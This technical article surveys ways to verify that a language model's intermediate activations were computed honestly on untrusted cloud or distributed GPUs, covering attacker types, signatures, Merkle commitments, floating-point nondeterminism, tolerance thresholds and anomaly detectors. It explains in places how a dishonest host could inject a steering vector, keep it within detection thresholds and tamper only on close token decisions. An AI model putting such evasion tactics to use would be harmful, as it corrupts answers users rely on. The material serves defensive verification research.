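# Verifying the integrity of a language model's intermediate activations when inference runs on untrusted machines

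## Where activations can be altered, and who is in a position to check

A language model computes an answer by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a fixed sequence of layers. The prompt and the model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) determine what those numbers should be. Verifying the integrity of the activations means checking that a particular run produced the correct numbers. If someone changes them partway through, the answer can change too, even if the user sent the right prompt and the weight file on disk exactly matches the advertised one.

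The problem arises because most users do not own the machines that run the model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a user sends a prompt to an external cloud, pays for the computation, and has to trust that a remote GPU ran the model without tampering. Its example is a hospital workstation that sends a clinical record to a medical model in someone else's data centre. Re-running the model locally is expensive, and acting on a forged diagnosis could be disastrous. In this example, the hospital is the verifier, the party that wants to check the computation, and the cloud company is the provider, which runs the inference and claims to have followed an agreed specification.

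### From tokens to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. Then the layers go to work. Each one computes an update and adds it to the vector it received:

h_ℓ(t) = h_{ℓ−1}(t) + u_ℓ( h_{ℓ−1}(1), …, h_{ℓ−1}(t) )

Here t is the token's position in the text, ℓ is the layer number, and h_ℓ(t) is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for that token between two layers. The update u_ℓ comes from attention, which uses only the hidden states of this token and earlier ones, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Intermediate activations include both the hidden states and the values computed inside a layer, such as the results of individual matrix products. After the last layer, the model converts the newest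 token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The serving software then draws the next token from those probabilities or picks the most likely one.

The whole prompt is available at the start, so a GPU can process all its tokens together at each layer. During this phase, called prefill, the server stores the vectors that the attention of later tokens will need, for each token and layer (the key-value cache). The model then generates output one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each step runs the previous token through every layer, so it cannot begin until that token exists. Decoding is slow for the amount of arithmetic it involves, because the GPU has to read the weights from memory again at each step and does little computation with them.

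A verifier who already has the finished answer doesn't have to regenerate it one token at a time. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a protocol for checking inference on networks of strangers' GPUs, is based on this. The verifier joins the prompt and answer into one text and runs the model on it as though it were all prompt. A single parallel pass then yields every hidden state that the provider should have had. This trusted re-run, called a replay, does about as many multiplications per token as the original run, but it is faster because it does them in parallel. A replay takes the tokens as given, so it doesn't by itself show whether the provider drew them fairly from the model's probabilities.

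### The work split over several machines

A large model's weights often do not fit on one GPU, so operators divide the layers among several. In the network that Wang and colleagues describe, each participant holds a contiguous block of layers. A scheduler sends the current text to the machine with the first block, then carries the hidden states from each machine to the next. The last machine produces a token, which the scheduler sends back to the first machine, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. A stage host is a machine or operator that runs some of the layers.

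The running example is a hypothetical model with 80 layers split across four stage hosts, 20 layers each. The third host runs layers 41 to 60. Its operator has changed the code to add a fixed vector v to every hidden state leaving layer 45, and has chosen v to tilt the answers toward some product. The prompt is correct, and so are the weights on all four machines.

For any given text, layers 1 to 45 compute what they should. Layers 46 to 80 also compute correctly, but on the wrong input, so the fourth host returns a wrong result even though it is honest. Each layer adds its update to what it received, so v stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Layers 46 to 80 also store keys and values computed from the altered hidden states, and later tokens attend to them, so an operator who stopped adding v halfway through an answer would still influence the second half. Once the altered run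 has chosen a token that an honest run would not have chosen, even layer 1 processes a different text.

### Five attackers

The dishonest operator in the example is only one of the people who might alter activations. We distinguish five attackers because they have access to different parts of the system.

*Someone on the network link* can read and change the messages between machines but controls none of the machines. In the example, this attacker can reach the hidden states that leave layers 20, 40 and 60, but not those that leave layer 45, because they are never sent over the network. This category also includes an untrustworthy relay. In VeriLLM, all hidden states pass through the scheduler, and Wang and colleagues allow for a scheduler that alters, withholds or selectively forwards messages.

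*A dishonest stage host*, such as the third host in the example, runs part of the model and can change any value within its own layers.

*A cost-cutting provider* wants to bill for an expensive model while running something cheaper, and doesn't care what the answer says. Wang and colleagues list the likely methods: using a smaller model, using a quantised one (the same weights at lower numerical precision), stopping early, or passing off cached or invented hidden states as newly computed. Quantisation slightly changes nearly every activation in every layer, whereas the vector added by the operator in the example changes nothing before the output of layer 45 and may change everything after it.

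*An attacker with privileged software access to the server* might be a rogue administrator, or an intruder who has taken over the operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one machine among several customers) or the firmware beneath both. An honest provider may not know this has happened. *GuardAIn*, a paper on protecting models in the cloud, assumes that the owners of the model, the data and the machines distrust one another. NVIDIA similarly says that customers may want to shield data and weights from administrators, hypervisors and host operating systems. This is difficult because, as Anthropic notes in a paper on confidential inference, the mathematical operations need direct access to the inputs and weights and give direct access to the outputs. Inputs and weights protected by ordinary encryption must therefore be decrypted before the computation starts, and an intruder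 with access at that point can read them.

How often this happens is hard to say. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) lists manipulation, along with theft and misuse, among the growing risks from sophisticated adversaries, but the field evidence is mostly about theft. In an experiment of nearly 2 million requests to AI services, the researcher HD Moore planted traceable credentials in prompts and found signs of compromise at at least three hosting providers, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, which relays reporting by Ars Technica. The intruders got into systems that receive prompts and copied data, but nothing in the account suggests that they changed an answer.

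*An attacker with physical access* can open the case and attach equipment to the memory or to the wiring between components. Weis (2014) noted in *Protecting Data In Use From Firmware And Physical Attacks* that cloud computing had moved more and more machines out of the physical control of the people whose software ran on them. He also describes direct memory access, a standard feature that lets disks, network cards and graphics cards read and write main memory without going through the processor. It makes servers faster, but without proper controls it also lets a hostile device reach memory that should be off limits.

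One party can fill several of these roles. An operator who owns the machine hosting a stage has privileged software access and physical access from the start, so a defence that protects against a hacked hypervisor may still fail against the owner.

### What a signature settles

Message authentication codes and digital signatures are long-established, effective tools for detecting tampering on a network link. With a message authentication code, the sender computes a short tag from the message and a secret key shared with the receiver. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. A digital signature is created with a private key and checked with a public key, so third parties can check it too. Either method protects integrity in transit by ensuring that the receiver accepts only the hidden states that the sender sent.

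Integrity of computation is a different property: the sender computed those hidden states correctly. The operator in the running example adds v, runs layers 46 to 60, signs the result and passes it on. The signature is valid and the fourth host receives exactly what the third one produced, but the answer is still wrong.

VeriLLM checks separately who sent which values and whether those values are correct. Each host signs a short digest of its output, and the scheduler checks that signature and adds its own. A bad signature aborts the run. Wang and colleagues use this record to attribute a discrepancy to either the host or the relay. Other machines recompute the signed values to check whether they are right. If they find an error, the signatures make it hard for the host's operator to blame the network.

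### Eclypsium's demonstration

In October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published a demonstration that someone with access to a server's memory can change a model's answers. CNN's story, carried by Scripps News, describes two examples. A model assigned a far higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan than before, and a model on tampered hardware told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. According to CNN, the researchers altered the weights the model was using, on a computing platform made by NVIDIA. Eclypsium's own announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), presents NVIDIA as a partner in the work.

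A change to the weights in memory affects every request until someone reloads the model, whereas an attacker who alters hidden states has to do so again for each token, because each state exists only briefly. Both kinds of tampering leave the weight file on disk untouched and produce wrong hidden states, so a replay with clean weights on a clean machine could expose either. Hidden states sit in a server's memory during a run, as weights do, so someone with similar access could presumably reach them, but CNN's account contains no such case.

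According to Scripps News, the attacker needs a position on a network with access to either the data processing unit, a chip that helps to run data centres, or the baseboard management controller, a small computer for managing a server remotely. Certain security settings must also be switched off. Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026) explains that the controller runs underneath the operating system and can restart the machine and replace its firmware, while security software monitors the layer above. Researchers at the firm Lava found 36,872 of these controllers responding on the public internet. That count covers servers of every kind, and an exposed controller does not imply that the other protections are off, so the figure is a poor guide to how many AI servers are open to this attack.

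NVIDIA replied that it had found nothing in the scenarios that was new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack path. Eclypsium answered that such controls work only if operators configure and use them properly. Two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN thought them credible, and one of them, Joe FitzPatrick, called the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. Eclypsium sells protection for this layer of the machine, so it has a commercial interest in raising alarm. Still, the statements are compatible, and together they describe an old class of attack that also works on language models when the available protections are off. In the scheme of five attackers, this attack belongs under privileged software access because the attacker comes in over the network and never touches the machine.

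A remote customer normally cannot see which settings the operator has chosen unless the hardware supports attestation. NVIDIA describes attestation as a remote check that a workload runs in a trusted environment with the expected software. The model's answers may not reveal tampering either. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, reports Eclypsium's warning that a subtle change could make a coding model favor weaker certificate checks or an unsafe software dependency. A user might accept such code without checking it closely.

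### What the verifier has to work with

Which checks are open to a verifier depends on what it holds.

| The verifier has | It can | The main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The weights and a large enough GPU | Replay the run and compare hidden states | The cost of the extra run, and the need for a trusted machine |
| The weights but no GPU | Recompute small pieces, or test single matrix products | A full replay is too slow to be useful |
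| Neither weights nor GPU | Check a mathematical proof or a signed hardware report | It depends on the provider to supply one |
| Access to the server | Watch activations while the model runs | An attacker who controls the server can falsify the readings |
| A second provider | Send the same request twice and compare | A mismatch does not reveal which provider is wrong |

Customers of a company that keeps its weights secret usually start in the third row. They can buy the same model from a second provider if one sells it, but two resellers may send their requests to the same machines. Baser and colleagues object to replay-based checks because the verifier needs the weights and a lot of GPU memory, and because the checks expose internal states that may be private. Their own scheme doesn't require the verifier to have a GPU, but it does need a trusted party to publish the model and set up the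 cryptography beforehand.

Wang and colleagues have GPU owners in the network check each other's work. Owners who hold the same block of layers take turns, with one computing for the user while others recheck the result. Both jobs use the same message formats so that an owner cannot tell which one their machine is doing. The user then needs neither weights nor hardware, but has to trust that most of the verifiers in the whole network are honest.

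### Commitments, soundness and completeness

A verifier that can check hidden states will rarely want to see all of them. Suppose each hidden state in the running example has 8,192 two-byte numbers, or about 16 kilobytes. A 1,000-token text passing through 80 layers produces 80,000 hidden states, or roughly 1.3 gigabytes for a single request. Sending a few of them takes little bandwidth, but a provider who learns which ones the verifier wants can prepare correct values for only those.

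A commitment is a short value that the provider sends in advance and that fixes all the data behind it. When the provider later reveals part of that data, which is called opening the commitment, the verifier can check that it matches the original data. The essential property, which Baser and colleagues call position-binding, is that nobody with realistic computing power can open the same position to two different values.

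The commonest construction is the Merkle tree. It needs a hash function H, which turns any data into a short string (often 32 bytes) in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Let x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ be the hidden states that leave the four stage hosts for one token. These are the four leaves of the tree. The provider hashes each of them, then hashes the results in pairs, where ‖ means writing one string after another:

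g₁ = H(x₁), g₂ = H(x₂), g₃ = H(x₃), g₄ = H(x₄)

g₁₂ = H(g₁ ‖ g₂), g₃₄ = H(g₃ ‖ g₄)

root = H(g₁₂ ‖ g₃₄)

The provider first sends only the root, which is the commitment. If the verifier later asks for x₃, the provider sends x₃ together with g₄ and g₁₂. The verifier hashes x₃ to get g₃, combines it with g₄ to get g₃₄, combines g₁₂ with that, and compares the result with the root it received earlier. If x₃ had changed in the meantime, the roots would differ. Besides the hidden state, the verifier needs two hashes, one for each level of the tree. A tree over all 80,000 hidden states has 17 levels, so opening one hidden state takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes.

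This shows only that the provider committed to x₃, not that the model produced it. The third host can commit to a hidden state that carries the effect of v and open the commitment successfully. Baser and colleagues say that their own commitment checks do not establish provenance. To catch the alteration, the verifier must also obtain x₂ and, because attention draws on earlier tokens, the corresponding hidden states for those tokens. It can then run layers 41 to 60 itself and compare the result with x₃.

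Two terms describe how good such a check is. A check is sound if a false claim passes with at most a stated probability, ε. Baser and colleagues write the requirement like this, with M(x) for the honest output on input x and y for the output that the provider claims:

Pr[ the verifier accepts y, and y ≠ M(x) ] ≤ ε

Suppose the verifier waits for the commitment, picks one of the four hosts at random and recomputes that host's layers without error. The third host then escapes detection with probability 3/4. If its operator tampers with ten requests and the verifier makes a fresh random choice for each, the chance of escaping all ten checks is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6 percent. An operator who tampers with only one important request still has a 75 percent chance of escaping. The error bound ε applies only to the property it is defined for, so a small ε for the commitment does not imply a small ε for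 the answer. Baser and colleagues claim a negligible error only for their commitment checks, while their ε for a wrong output is statistical and depends on which positions the verifier challenges.

Completeness requires that an honest provider pass the check, with probability 1 in Baser and colleagues' definition. But two honest machines can round the same sums differently, and a verifier that requires identical numbers will then reject honest work. Practical checks that compare activations therefore allow some tolerance, and an attacker whose changes stay within that tolerance also passes the check.

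## Why two honest runs disagree

A verifier with the weights and a GPU can replay the text, hash the resulting hidden states, and compare those hashes with the ones the provider sent. But a mismatch doesn't prove tampering, because honest runs rarely match bit for bit and a hash doesn't show how large a difference is. If one number in a hidden state differs in its last digit, the two hashes have no more in common than if the provider had made up the whole vector.

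### The order of addition

Computers store fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Every addition rounds its result to fit. Suppose the format keeps three significant digits and the task is to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4:

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 → 100 + 0.4 → 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) → 100 + 0.8 → 101

The exact answer is 100.8. In the first line, each 0.4 is lost to rounding when it is added. In the second, the two small numbers are added first, and their sum is large enough to affect the rounded total. Floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that how the numbers are grouped can change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab post by Horace He, reports 102 different totals from adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders.

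Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight binary digits of precision, or fewer than three decimal digits. GPUs usually hold running totals at higher precision, which makes the errors smaller than in this example but doesn't eliminate them. Each hidden state in the running example has 8,192 numbers, so multiplying it by a matrix means adding 8,192 terms for each output number, and those terms can be grouped in a great many ways.

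### What changes the order

A typical pass through a language model's layers contains no operation whose result depends on which GPU core finishes first, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on one GPU gave identical bits every time. Thinking Machines Lab therefore considers the popular explanation for differing runs, that parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, mostly wrong for language models.

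Two honest runs disagree mainly because the server's load changes between them. Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up their sums according to the batch size. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and adds the partial results at the end. Users can't see how many other people are sending requests, so the variation looks random to them.

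Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, traced this through vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source inference engines. In both, the number of pieces the attention kernel cuts the key-value cache into depends on the batch. If several GPUs share the work inside a layer (tensor parallelism), each holds part of a sum, and the method for adding the parts depends on how much data the batch sends. Using four GPUs instead of two also changes the grouping. The split in the running example falls between layers and leaves every sum whole, so it adds no noise unless a host uses tensor parallelism for its 20 layers.

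Hardware matters too, because GPUs differ in core count and memory. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) note in *Verde* that even on one device, arranging the same data differently in memory can alter the order of operations. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, add differences in software versions and a problem specific to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. If experts have limited capacity, the other requests in the batch can affect which ones a token gets. The two runs then use different weights for that token, and their results can differ by much more than rounding would produce.

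A replay adds another difference because it processes the whole text at once, while the provider generated the answer token by token. An engine groups its attention sums differently when it reads in 100 tokens and then generates 50 than when it reads in all 150. Reinforcement learning trainers recompute generated text in much the same way as a verifier would. Xin and colleagues found that, with the engines' standard settings, the trainers' recomputed values matched the originals bit for bit on only 1.0 to 47.7 percent of tokens.

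### One prompt, 80 answers

The best-known measurement of the effect comes from the same Thinking Machines Lab post. The lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" through Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The software always chose the most likely token (greedy decoding), so random sampling could not cause the differences. The runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With kernels that fix the order of the sums, all 1,000 answers were identical throughout.

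The hidden states behind those 102 matching tokens may still have differed from the start, because noise changes the text only when it changes which token ranks first. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch they diverged almost at once. Xin and colleagues changed only the load on an SGLang server and got different final answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems.

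A replay of the finished text avoids this drift, which leaves only the rounding difference in the activations and any difference in expert routing.

### Removing the noise

One solution is to make honest runs identical with a batch-invariant kernel, which adds the numbers for a given request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. For attention, Thinking Machines Lab does this by splitting the cache into pieces of a fixed size and letting the number of pieces vary, so a cache of 1,000 tokens always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. This makes the kernel slower because it can no longer adapt to the load.

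LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang built its deterministic mode on these kernels. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts that mode's overhead at about 34 percent. Others have measured much higher overheads, partly because the overhead depends on the workload.

| Method | Test | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
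| First batch-invariant kernels, in vLLM | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 requests | 55 seconds, or 42 with a better attention kernel, instead of 26 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 11 simultaneous requests, one of which needs determinism | 415 tokens per second instead of 931 | Gond and colleagues |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on several GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per output token | Xin and colleagues |
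| Detent | The same | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per output token | Xin and colleagues |
| RepOps | Llama-3.1-8B on one A100 | 98 percent more time for inference | Arun and colleagues |

Detent has much lower overhead because it keeps fast kernels that are already batch-invariant and fixes only the few settings that the engine would otherwise choose based on the batch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports batch-invariant kernels with minimal overhead, though that is its developers' own assessment. Other designs leave the kernels unchanged. *CoRun* (2026) pads the work to a repeatable shape so that ordinary kernels use the same order of operations each time. LLM-42 generates tokens the fast way, replays them in fixed-size windows, and discards any that differ. In its tests, more than half of the requests had no tokens discarded. It looks as though determinism could come with little overhead,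 at least for operators willing to tune their systems for it.

Inference engines' support for batch invariance is still uneven. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* labels the feature beta and lists several dozen tested models. The feature works on NVIDIA GPUs with compute capability 8.0 or higher and on some AMD and Intel chips. An older release required capability 9.0, the generation of the H100. New kernels can also break batch invariance without anyone noticing. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 published results of systems in which AI agents write GPU kernels, and confirmed 19 violations of batch invariance.

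Thinking Machines Lab warns that even with batch invariance, results can still change with the GPU or the software version. The verifier therefore has to know the provider's GPU type, engine and settings, and use the same ones. If they all match, the verifier can compare hashes and detect any v added by the operator in the running example that changes even one stored bit.

RepOps, a library that Arun and colleagues wrote for Verde, their protocol for settling disputes between providers, removes the need for matching GPUs. It computes each entry of a matrix product in one fixed sequence and gets its parallelism by working on many entries at once. It also replaces functions such as the exponential, which different chips may calculate differently. The hardware must follow the same arithmetic standard, IEEE-754, which specifies how each operation rounds. Arun and colleagues chose 32-bit numbers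 because GPUs support the standard most widely at that precision. Inference with a 1-billion-parameter Llama took 58 percent longer on an A100 and 218 percent longer on the older T4. Those figures compare RepOps with ordinary 32-bit inference, so the penalty is probably steeper for a provider who would otherwise use a faster 16-bit format. RepOps also runs on only one GPU per machine, which rules out the largest models. (Zero-knowledge proofs usually avoid rounding differences by converting the model to integers.)

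### Allowing for the noise

The alternative is to accept small differences. The verifier measures how far apart honest runs get, sets a threshold τ somewhat above that, and accepts a hidden state if

‖h_provider − h_replay‖ ≤ τ

where ‖·‖ is the length of the difference vector. This lets providers use whatever GPUs and kernels they like, but it gives an attacker room. Suppose honest noise never exceeds N. If the attacker adds a vector δ to an otherwise honest hidden state, the total difference is at most N + ‖δ‖, so any δ no longer than τ − N is certain to pass.

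Yao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, calibrated a protocol of this kind by running 50 inputs per model on four types of GPU, recording the largest differences at each operation, and tripling them for safety. Their test compares whole distributions of differences, but under the simpler rule above, a threshold of 3N always lets through a deliberate change of up to 2N. An attacker who happens to run the same GPU and kernels as the verifier adds almost no noise, so they can make a deliberate change of nearly 3N.

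A verifier who accepts more kinds of hardware has to set τ higher. Karvonen and colleagues pool honest runs from every configuration they consider acceptable. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, pooling runs from A100 and H200 GPUs made their token-based test worse at detecting that a provider had raised the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. The test performed well again when provider and verifier both used H200s.

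### Whether a small change grows or fades

How much harm a change within the tolerance can do depends on what the later layers make of it. Each layer adds an update to the hidden state, so a small deviation δ passes through layer ℓ roughly like this:

δ_ℓ ≈ δ_{ℓ−1} + J_ℓ δ_{ℓ−1}, and therefore ‖δ_ℓ‖ ≤ (1 + ρ_ℓ) ‖δ_{ℓ−1}‖

Here δ collects the deviations at all token positions, J_ℓ is the matrix of derivatives of the update, and ρ_ℓ is the largest factor by which J_ℓ can stretch a vector. *Numerical Fragility in Transformers* (2025) uses this bound in its theory of rounding errors. If ρ were 0.1 at every layer, the 35 layers after layer 45 in the running example could enlarge a deviation at most 28-fold (1.1³⁵). The deviation may instead shrink if the updates point against it. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) calculated the derivatives for each part of a trained model and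 found that attention and feed-forward networks expand small deviations, while normalisation and the residual connection (adding the update to the old state) counteract the expansion.

Ordinary rounding noise seems to stay small. *TTrace* (2025) measured it in transformers of up to 128 layers and found that the relative error stayed within a small multiple of the number format's precision. Yao and colleagues saw differences of about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ between GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic, with occasional spikes but no steady growth with depth.

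In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the input vectors of Llama-3.1-8B by minuscule amounts and sometimes saw the change grow more than a million-fold. Most of these changes had no effect because rounding erased them. A few caused a sudden jump, but even the largest shifts in the final hidden state were between about 0.0001 and 0.015. The million-fold growth is consistent with the earlier results if a change far below the rounding level either vanishes or grows to about the size of ordinary noise and then levels off.

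Two honest runs can diverge over many steps. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) compares two runs of a feedback loop around a small Qwen model, with only the batch changed. The most likely tokens eventually differed in 173 of 192 chaotic settings, but in only 7 of 192 settings where the loop had settled into a repeating cycle.

None of this tightly limits a deliberate change, because an attacker can choose the direction that later layers amplify most. Yao and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knows the whole model and may alter the result of every operation. The attacker used gradient descent to look for changes that would give a chosen token the highest score while staying within the thresholds. No attack succeeded against thresholds measured on real GPUs. On Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4 percent succeeded against looser limits derived from worst-case rounding,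 or 12.6 percent with the loosest version.

The zero success rate is limited reassurance because Yao and colleagues picked the tokens to promote at random from bands of the vocabulary. Even in the nearest band, a typical target started roughly 18 points behind the leading token's score. With the safety factor of three, the failed attacks still closed about 2 points of that gap, and a 2-point change multiplies the odds of one token against another by nearly eight. If the same method works as well on the runner-up, it should be able to change the chosen token when the top two scores are close, without breaching any threshold.

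Close decisions are fairly common. In the prompts that Islam and colleagues tested on Llama-3.1-8B, the top two scores were only about 0.6 apart on average. They found that near an exact tie, changing the input in steps of 10⁻¹⁰ made the top choice switch back and forth.

The operator in the running example could therefore shrink v until it fits within τ and still win some of the close calls between the favoured product and a rival. Adding the same v to every token is risky because a verifier can average the differences over many tokens, which partly cancels the rounding noise but not v. If the noise were independent from token to token, averaging over 10,000 tokens would shrink it a hundredfold. A more careful operator would tamper only at the close calls, leaving most of the hidden states that a verifier sampled unaltered. Because the third host doesn't run the final layers, its operator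 would need a copy of their weights and extra computing time to find those tokens.

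## Looking for abnormal activations without re-running the model

The verifier can use less compute than a replay by checking only whether a hidden state is normal for the model. It records and summarises activations from many honest runs in advance, then raises an alarm when a new activation falls outside the usual range. But this range has to cover every kind of text, so it is much wider than the rounding differences between a replay and the original run.

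Most of these checks come from research on hardware reliability. A cosmic ray or an ageing transistor can flip a bit in a GPU's arithmetic without triggering an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Other evidence comes from research on steering vectors, which are added to hidden states to change a model's behaviour, much as the operator in the running example adds v.

To compare the checks, suppose v is either large (as long as a typical hidden state) or small (5 percent of that length). Suppose also that v is spread evenly over all 8,192 numbers and is perpendicular to the hidden state, as two unrelated directions nearly are in that many dimensions.

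### Limits on each value

The simplest check stores the lowest and highest normal value for each layer. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, which did this for image networks. It took the limits from training data and reset any value outside them to the nearest limit rather than raising an alarm. In one test, a single fault changed a self-driving car's steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91. It reduced the share of faults that corrupted the output from 14.92 to 0.44 percent in classifiers and from 23.76 to 2.49 percent in driving networks. The overhead averaged about 0.5 percent.

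This crude check works because a random error usually has to be large to do harm. In 16-bit floating point, flipping the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768, while flipping the last bit changes the value too little to matter. Chen and colleagues argue that most operations in these networks are monotone, so a larger deviation in the input produces a larger deviation in the output. A large error at the output was therefore probably large where it began.

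Language models are harder to protect this way. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *FT2* that collecting limits from training data took 4.7 to 217.5 hours on an A100 GPU. Limits from the wrong data can also make honest runs less accurate. When the researchers protected a question-answering model with limits from other datasets, its share of correct answers dropped by 1.09 to 1.81 percent with no fault present. Without protection, single bit flips corrupted only 0.92 to 3.03 percent of answers, so the wrong limits could do about as much harm as the faults themselves.

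FT2 records the smallest and largest values in each protected layer while the model generates the first token, doubles them, and uses the results as limits for all later tokens. The limits take up 288 to 512 bytes per model, and the method added 3.42 percent to the running time. It reduced the rate of corrupted answers by an average of 92.92 percent across seven models.

FT2 sets no range limits for the first token. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because generating that token took less than 9 percent of the running time and faults there rarely spoiled the answer, provided that the software corrected invalid numbers. But *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) found the first token especially fragile to computation faults, partly because it is often the answer in multiple-choice tasks. The gap is worse against tampering, because an operator who adds v from the start also adds it to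 the values from which FT2 takes its limits.

Limits recorded from clean runs wouldn't help much either. In a hidden state of 8,192 numbers, a typical number is about 1/90 of the vector's length (√8,192 ≈ 90.5), so even the large v changes each number by only about the size of a typical number. The limits have to be far wider than that because clean runs also produce a few very large values. The large v would probably stay within the limits, and the small one almost certainly would.

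### Length and direction

A check on the norm, or length, of the whole vector combines many small changes into one figure. The verifier stores a mean and a spread for each layer, or 160 numbers for the 80-layer model, and does 8,192 multiplications per token at each layer. Adding v at right angles gives

‖h + v‖ = √(‖h‖² + ‖v‖²)

The large v lengthens the hidden state by 41 percent, which should be noticeable at a layer where lengths in honest runs are fairly steady. The small v lengthens it by about 0.1 percent, too little to distinguish from the ordinary variation between tokens.

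Some norm checks need no record of normal runs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, multiplying a row w of a weight matrix by an input x can never give a result larger than the product of their lengths:

|w · x| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖x‖

Any result that exceeds this bound by more than a small allowance for rounding must be wrong. *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) studies such bounds as a simpler alternative to checksums for matrix products. However, they are loose. For two unrelated vectors of 8,192 numbers, the result is typically about 1/90 of the bound, so an error could make it roughly 90 times larger without exceeding the bound. The bound also covers only the multiplication, but the operator in the running example then adds v.

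Another option is to compare successive layers. Since each layer adds an update to the state it received, the states before and after it usually point in similar directions. Their cosine similarity measures this:

cos(h₄₄, h₄₅) = (h₄₄ · h₄₅) / (‖h₄₄‖ ‖h₄₅‖)

If the honest value is 0.95 and v is at right angles to both states, the large v lowers the value to 0.67 and the small v lowers it to 0.949. Unlike the norm check, this check doesn't flag a token just because its hidden state is unusually long at both layers. But it requires access to the states before and after layer 45, inside the third host. An outsider sees only the states that leave layers 40 and 60, which may differ a lot even in an honest run because 20 layers of updates separate them.

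*TrainSDC* (2026) evaluates a similar lightweight alarm for training rather than inference. The alarm combines a check called the Residual Gain Guard with recomputation of part of the attention calculation, and either can trigger a replay of the training step. On two small models, it raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. It caught 78 to 86 percent of faults that corrupted 100,000 numbers, but only 41 to 43 percent of those that corrupted ten.

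### Distance from a reference distribution

All the checks so far ignore which numbers in a hidden state normally rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

D(h)² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

μ is the average honest hidden state at a given layer, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers in the state varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where honest hidden states vary little. A state can then stand out because of an unusual combination of values, even if each value is normal by itself.

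This takes much more storage. For one layer, Σ⁻¹ has 8,192² (about 67 million) entries, which take up 268 megabytes at four bytes each. All 80 layers need about 21 gigabytes. The check also does about 67 million multiplications per token at each layer. If the model in the running example has 70 billion weights, that is roughly 8 percent of the multiplications the layer itself does. Keeping only the variance of each number takes far less storage and computation, but it discards the information about combinations.

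Suppose, for simplicity, that honest hidden states follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with independent and equal variation in every direction. Then D² averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of 128. The large v adds about 8,192, or 64 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. The small v adds about 20, or only 0.16 standard deviations.

A verifier who knows the direction of v can do much better. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, derive the best test for a known vector when hidden states are normally distributed. It computes

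s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and raises an alarm when s is too high. Adding v shifts s by √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v) standard deviations, which in the simplified case comes to 4.5 for the small v. With the threshold at 3 standard deviations, this test would catch it on about 94 percent of tokens. The Mahalanobis distance misses it because it adds up the random variation in all 8,192 directions, while s measures only one.

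Even a good test needs a strict threshold because the verifier checks so many hidden states. An honest state exceeds 3 standard deviations about 0.13 percent of the time, so checking all 80,000 hidden states of an honest 1,000-token request would give about 100 false alarms. The verifier can raise the threshold or combine the evidence from a whole answer before deciding.

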